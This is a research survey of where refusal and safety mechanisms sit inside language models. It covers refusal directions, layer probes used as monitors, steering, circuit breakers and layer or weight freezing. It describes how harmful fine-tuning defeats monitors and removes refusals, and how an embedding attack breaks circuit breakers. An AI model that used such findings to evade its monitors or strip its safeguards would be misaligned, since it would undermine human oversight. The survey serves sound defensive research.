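Safety measures differ in what they require of the layer where they are applied. A monitor, which checks a model's activations for signs of trouble, works if those signs are readable at its layer. Steering works if a change at its layer alters the model's output. Permanently removing a harmful ability requires that no other part of the model can supply it. Similarly, freezing layers to protect refusals during further training requires that changes to the other layers cannot remove those refusals. This matters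 in practice because people with access to a model's weights can usually remove most of its refusals with few resources.

### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction in the residual stream was necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models it studied. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. The test of necessity covered all layers at once, so it doesn't tie refusal to a particular depth.

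According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and others showed in 2025 that families of directions can each control refusal, and Zhao and others separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the tokens of the request, and the refusal direction appears at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) suppress the refusal, but the model still represents the request as harmful.

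*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, but steering along them led to a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders found that the kinds of refusal share a core of features, which may explain the shared trade-off, and that each kind also has its own features that affect the style of the refusal. A single direction may therefore work well for controlling whether a model refuses but not fully describe how it refuses.

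The direction isn't confined to a narrow band of layers either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that unlearned planted facts, examined it in four models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. In all four, refusal still depended on the direction at the final layer.

### Monitoring one layer

Lee and colleagues also trained probes at four depths to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was between 0.958 and 0.972. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that more than half of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B Chat could each make this distinction with over 95% accuracy, so a monitor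 has many places to read from.

Most of this readability is present before safety training. Three models scored between 0.907 and 0.944 before safety training and between 0.946 and 0.976 after it. A classifier based only on which words a request contained scored about 0.84.

A monitor may also need to keep working after the model changes. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples each, the original probes still ranked requests fairly well, with scores from 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of 72 tests, the probes classified no more than 60% of requests correctly, where guessing would get 50%, because their thresholds no longer fit the scores. Suppose a probe gives harmful requests a score of 2 and harmless ones −2, and flags anything above 0. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, the harmful requests still rank higher, at −1 against −5, but the probe no longer flags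 them.

The researchers then reset the thresholds using only harmless requests. The table compares the probes' ranking scores in the original models with their accuracy after fine-tuning and the reset. Flagging every request would have been 67% accurate.

| Model and measure | 30% depth | 45% depth | 60% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, original AUROC | 0.946 | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
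| OLMo-2-7B, accuracy after fine-tuning | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original AUROC | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy after fine-tuning | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |

Someone who chose the layer by testing the original OLMo model would have picked one of the two deeper layers, where the monitor later did worst. The monitor may have done better at the early layers because fine-tuning changed their activations less. The accuracies are probably higher than they would be on new requests, since the researchers tested the probes on the same requests they had trained them on. In a separate test on new requests to Llama, resetting the threshold raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%.

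*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the activations at selected layers to find harmless-looking training examples that would weaken a model's refusals, so that developers can remove them before fine-tuning. This can work even if refusals don't depend on those layers, as long as the risky examples can be identified from the activations.

### Steering from one layer

A layer where information can be read may still be a poor place to steer the model, as the layer chosen with the tuned lens for analogy problems showed. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that the attention heads that best detected harmful requests were not the parts that refusals depended on most.

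*SLDR* (2026) found that strengthening the contribution of some safety-sensitive layers made the model refuse more, while strengthening others made it refuse less, the opposite of what their label suggests. A method that ranks layers only by the size of their effect would group both kinds together, although a developer would want to adjust them in opposite directions.

The effect of steering can also depend on the rest of the model. Lee and colleagues tried to restore refusals in fine-tuned models by copying activations from the original model. Copying the whole residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B restored the refusal rate on harmful requests to between 77% and 91%. Copying only the refusal direction into the damaged layers recovered little. So a direction that is sufficient for refusal in an intact model may not be sufficient once other parts have changed.

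Refusal rates alone can make a steering layer look better than it is. One repair that Lee and colleagues tried reached a refusal rate of 98% on harmful requests but also refused 66% of harmless ones. A developer choosing a layer should therefore compare several on both kinds of request, using equally strong interventions. Even then, the best layer for steering need not be where the model computes refusal. Wang and Veitch's experiments with random heads showed that a model's truthfulness can easily be changed by intervening away from where the model computes it, and the same may be true of refusal.

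### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change a model's weights so that its activations go off course when it starts to produce something harmful. Despite the name, the method doesn't begin by identifying a circuit. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model on two sets of text, one harmful and one ordinary. With h for the activations at the chosen layers, the two losses are

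reroute loss = max(0, cosine similarity of h_new and h_old) on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖ on ordinary text

The reroute loss is lowest when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, or at a wider angle. The retain loss keeps activations for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the reroute loss and gradually moves weight to the retain loss until the two are equal. Unlike RMU, the method has no target length to tune.

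Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and tested two models against a range of attacks not used in training. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 and from 8.05 to 8.00.

These results compare circuit breakers with refusal training and adversarial training, not with the same losses applied at other layers. They are evidence that the method works against many attacks, but not that layers 10 and 20 are special. In a standard transformer, everything earlier layers contribute must pass through the residual stream at layer 20 to reach layer 21. An intervention there can therefore block a harmful answer regardless of which earlier layers produced it.

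The reroute loss also doesn't require the model to lose information. If the old activation was (3, 4) and the new one is (4, −3), the cosine similarity is zero, and so is the loss. But the new vector is the old one rotated by 90 degrees. Later layers tuned to the old direction can't use it, although rotating it back would restore the original activation. Training may be more destructive in practice, but the loss doesn't ensure it.

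Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the models by changing their input embeddings and reached a 100% success rate. Zou and colleagues had reported 15.7% and 9.6% for a weaker version of the attack. They describe this attack, which requires access to the model's internals, as unrealistically strong, but its success indicates that the models could still produce harmful answers with circuit breakers in place. Judging from the relearning tests on RMU, fine-tuning might also bring harmful knowledge back.

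### How researchers find safety layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* makes the most direct claim about depth, that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) describe the two stages of that paper's procedure and try to repeat them.

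The first stage compares activations at the last token of each request. At each layer, it measures the angle between the activations for two harmless requests, and the angle between those for a harmless and a harmful request. In the earliest layers, the two angles are about the same. The difference then grows quickly over a range of middle layers before leveling off. That range is the first estimate of the safety layers.

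The second stage adjusts the boundaries of this range. It multiplies all the weights in a candidate range by a constant, then counts how many of 731 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as "How to kill a Python process?", the model refuses. If strengthening the range makes the model more cautious, adding another safety layer to it should raise the number of refusals, and adding an unrelated layer should lower it. Refusals should therefore peak when the range ends at the last safety layer. The published range was layers 6 to 12 of 32, counting from 0, for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and layers 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini, which also has 32 layers.

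Li and colleagues repeated the first stage with nine other sets of harmful requests and got much the same curves in all four models. They couldn't reproduce the published results of the second stage, and new sets of alarming-sounding requests gave different boundaries. In Llama 2, the number of refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which is hard to reconcile with one continuous range.

The first stage is a reading experiment that shows where harmful and harmless requests become easier to tell apart. A model may tell them apart mostly by recognizing their subject. Models without safety training also distinguish them well, so the growing gap doesn't show that these layers determine whether a model refuses.

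Other studies often find similar depths. *Panacea* (2025) found that early and middle layers contributed most to safety in Llama 2 7B, and that most of the papers it reviewed agreed. But much of this agreement concerns one model. Lee and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which copying in the original activations restored refusals in damaged models. They found it about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B and about 80% of the way through Yi-1.5-9B.

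### Freezing safety layers

If refusals depend on certain layers, keeping those layers fixed during fine-tuning might preserve the refusals. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposes this and reports that it preserves much of a model's safety while maintaining performance on the new task. Its tests used both ordinary instructions and data containing backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

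Lee and colleagues froze the published layers and fine-tuned four models on 100 harmful examples instead. As a control, they froze the same number of layers elsewhere in each model. The models originally refused at least 93% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning with the published layers frozen, they refused between 0% and 19%. Freezing the published layers did not protect refusals clearly better than freezing the control layers in any of the four models.

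They also measured their own range of layers for each of six models. They copied the original model's residual stream into the damaged model, one layer at a time, and found the earliest layer where this restored at least half of the recoverable refusals. As in causal tracing, this layer need not itself compute anything about refusal. They then froze all layers up to about that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. With 100 harmful examples, refusal rates stayed at 3% or below in all six models.

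Freezing did help when there were fewer examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models refused, across three runs where all three were usable.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Early layers frozen | Same number of late layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
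| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

The control shows that the position of the frozen layers matters, at least in the first three models, but not that the measured boundary matters. In Llama, the researchers froze layers 0 to 17 in the main experiment and the last 18 layers, 14 to 31, in the control. Both sets include layer 15, where copying activations had begun to restore refusals, so the difference in results must come from freezing layers 0 to 13 rather than 18 to 31. A random set of early layers might have worked as well.

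This limited protection could still help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. When 5% of Llama's training examples were harmful, as might happen by accident, freezing kept the refusal rate between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned its task. When 15% were harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%.

Counting refusals also understates the effect of freezing at the highest dose. With the early layers frozen, all six models gave fewer answers that a separate model judged unsafe. In OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, while freezing late layers made almost no difference. Many of the answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical, without using any of the phrases that the researchers counted as refusals.

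After fine-tuning with layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, the earliest layer that could restore refusals moved from 15 to 27 or 28. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left it at 15. So when the freeze covered the region where the damage had first appeared, fine-tuning still stopped the refusals, but through other layers that the first measurement gave no particular reason to protect.

### Safety-critical weights

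Some researchers look for a location in width instead of depth. Wei and colleagues scored individual weights in Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat by how much the model's loss on refusals would change without them, then scored them again for ordinary tasks. They called a weight safety-critical if it mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary tasks. These weights made up about 3% of the model. A related method, which looked for combinations of weights, identified about 2.5% of each matrix's dimensions.

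The second score was important because many of the weights that mattered most for refusals also mattered for everything else. Selecting by the first score alone mostly found weights that the model needed to write sensibly. The two sets of weights overlapped less in MLPs than in attention.

Wei and colleagues then froze the weights that scored highest for refusals and fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals by accident. With 100 instructions and nothing frozen, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests. Compliance was still 94% with almost half of the weights frozen, and fell only to 89% with two-thirds frozen. With just 10 instructions, freezing two-thirds lowered compliance from 53% to 23%. They did not test freezing a random set of equal size, so even that improvement might have come from training fewer weights. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning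 creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

If safety really has its own set of weights, different examples of harmful requests should lead to the same set. Li and colleagues checked this for methods that select weights, neurons or parts of a fine-tuning update. They ran each method on ten sets of examples and measured the overlap as

overlap = number of items in all ten selections / number of items in any selection

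With Wei and colleagues' main method, the overlap in Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.29 when each selection contained the top 1% of weights. It fell to 0.18 after Li and colleagues removed the weights that were also important for ordinary tasks. They conclude that the methods don't find a stable region.

This measure is strict, however. Suppose each selection has 100 weights, of which 80 are in all ten selections and 20 are in no other. The overlap is 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29, even though any two selections share 80% of their weights. Ten random selections of 1% of the model's weights would have almost none in common. The result is compatible with the selections sharing many weights while the rest vary with the examples. But a developer who freezes only one selection could miss weights that matter for other kinds of harmful request.

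### Removing a harmful ability

Freezing and pruning experiments mostly concern refusals, which developers want to keep, rather than harmful abilities, such as knowing how to make a weapon, which they want to remove. Judging from Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths and Deeb and Roger's relearning tests, changing one layer is unlikely to permanently remove hazardous knowledge that a model learned in ordinary training. Refusal experiments support this only indirectly, because their models received new training data that could build a new route. A relearning test that trains the model on harmless facts from the same subject and holds out the hazardous details would be a better test of whether the old knowledge was still there.
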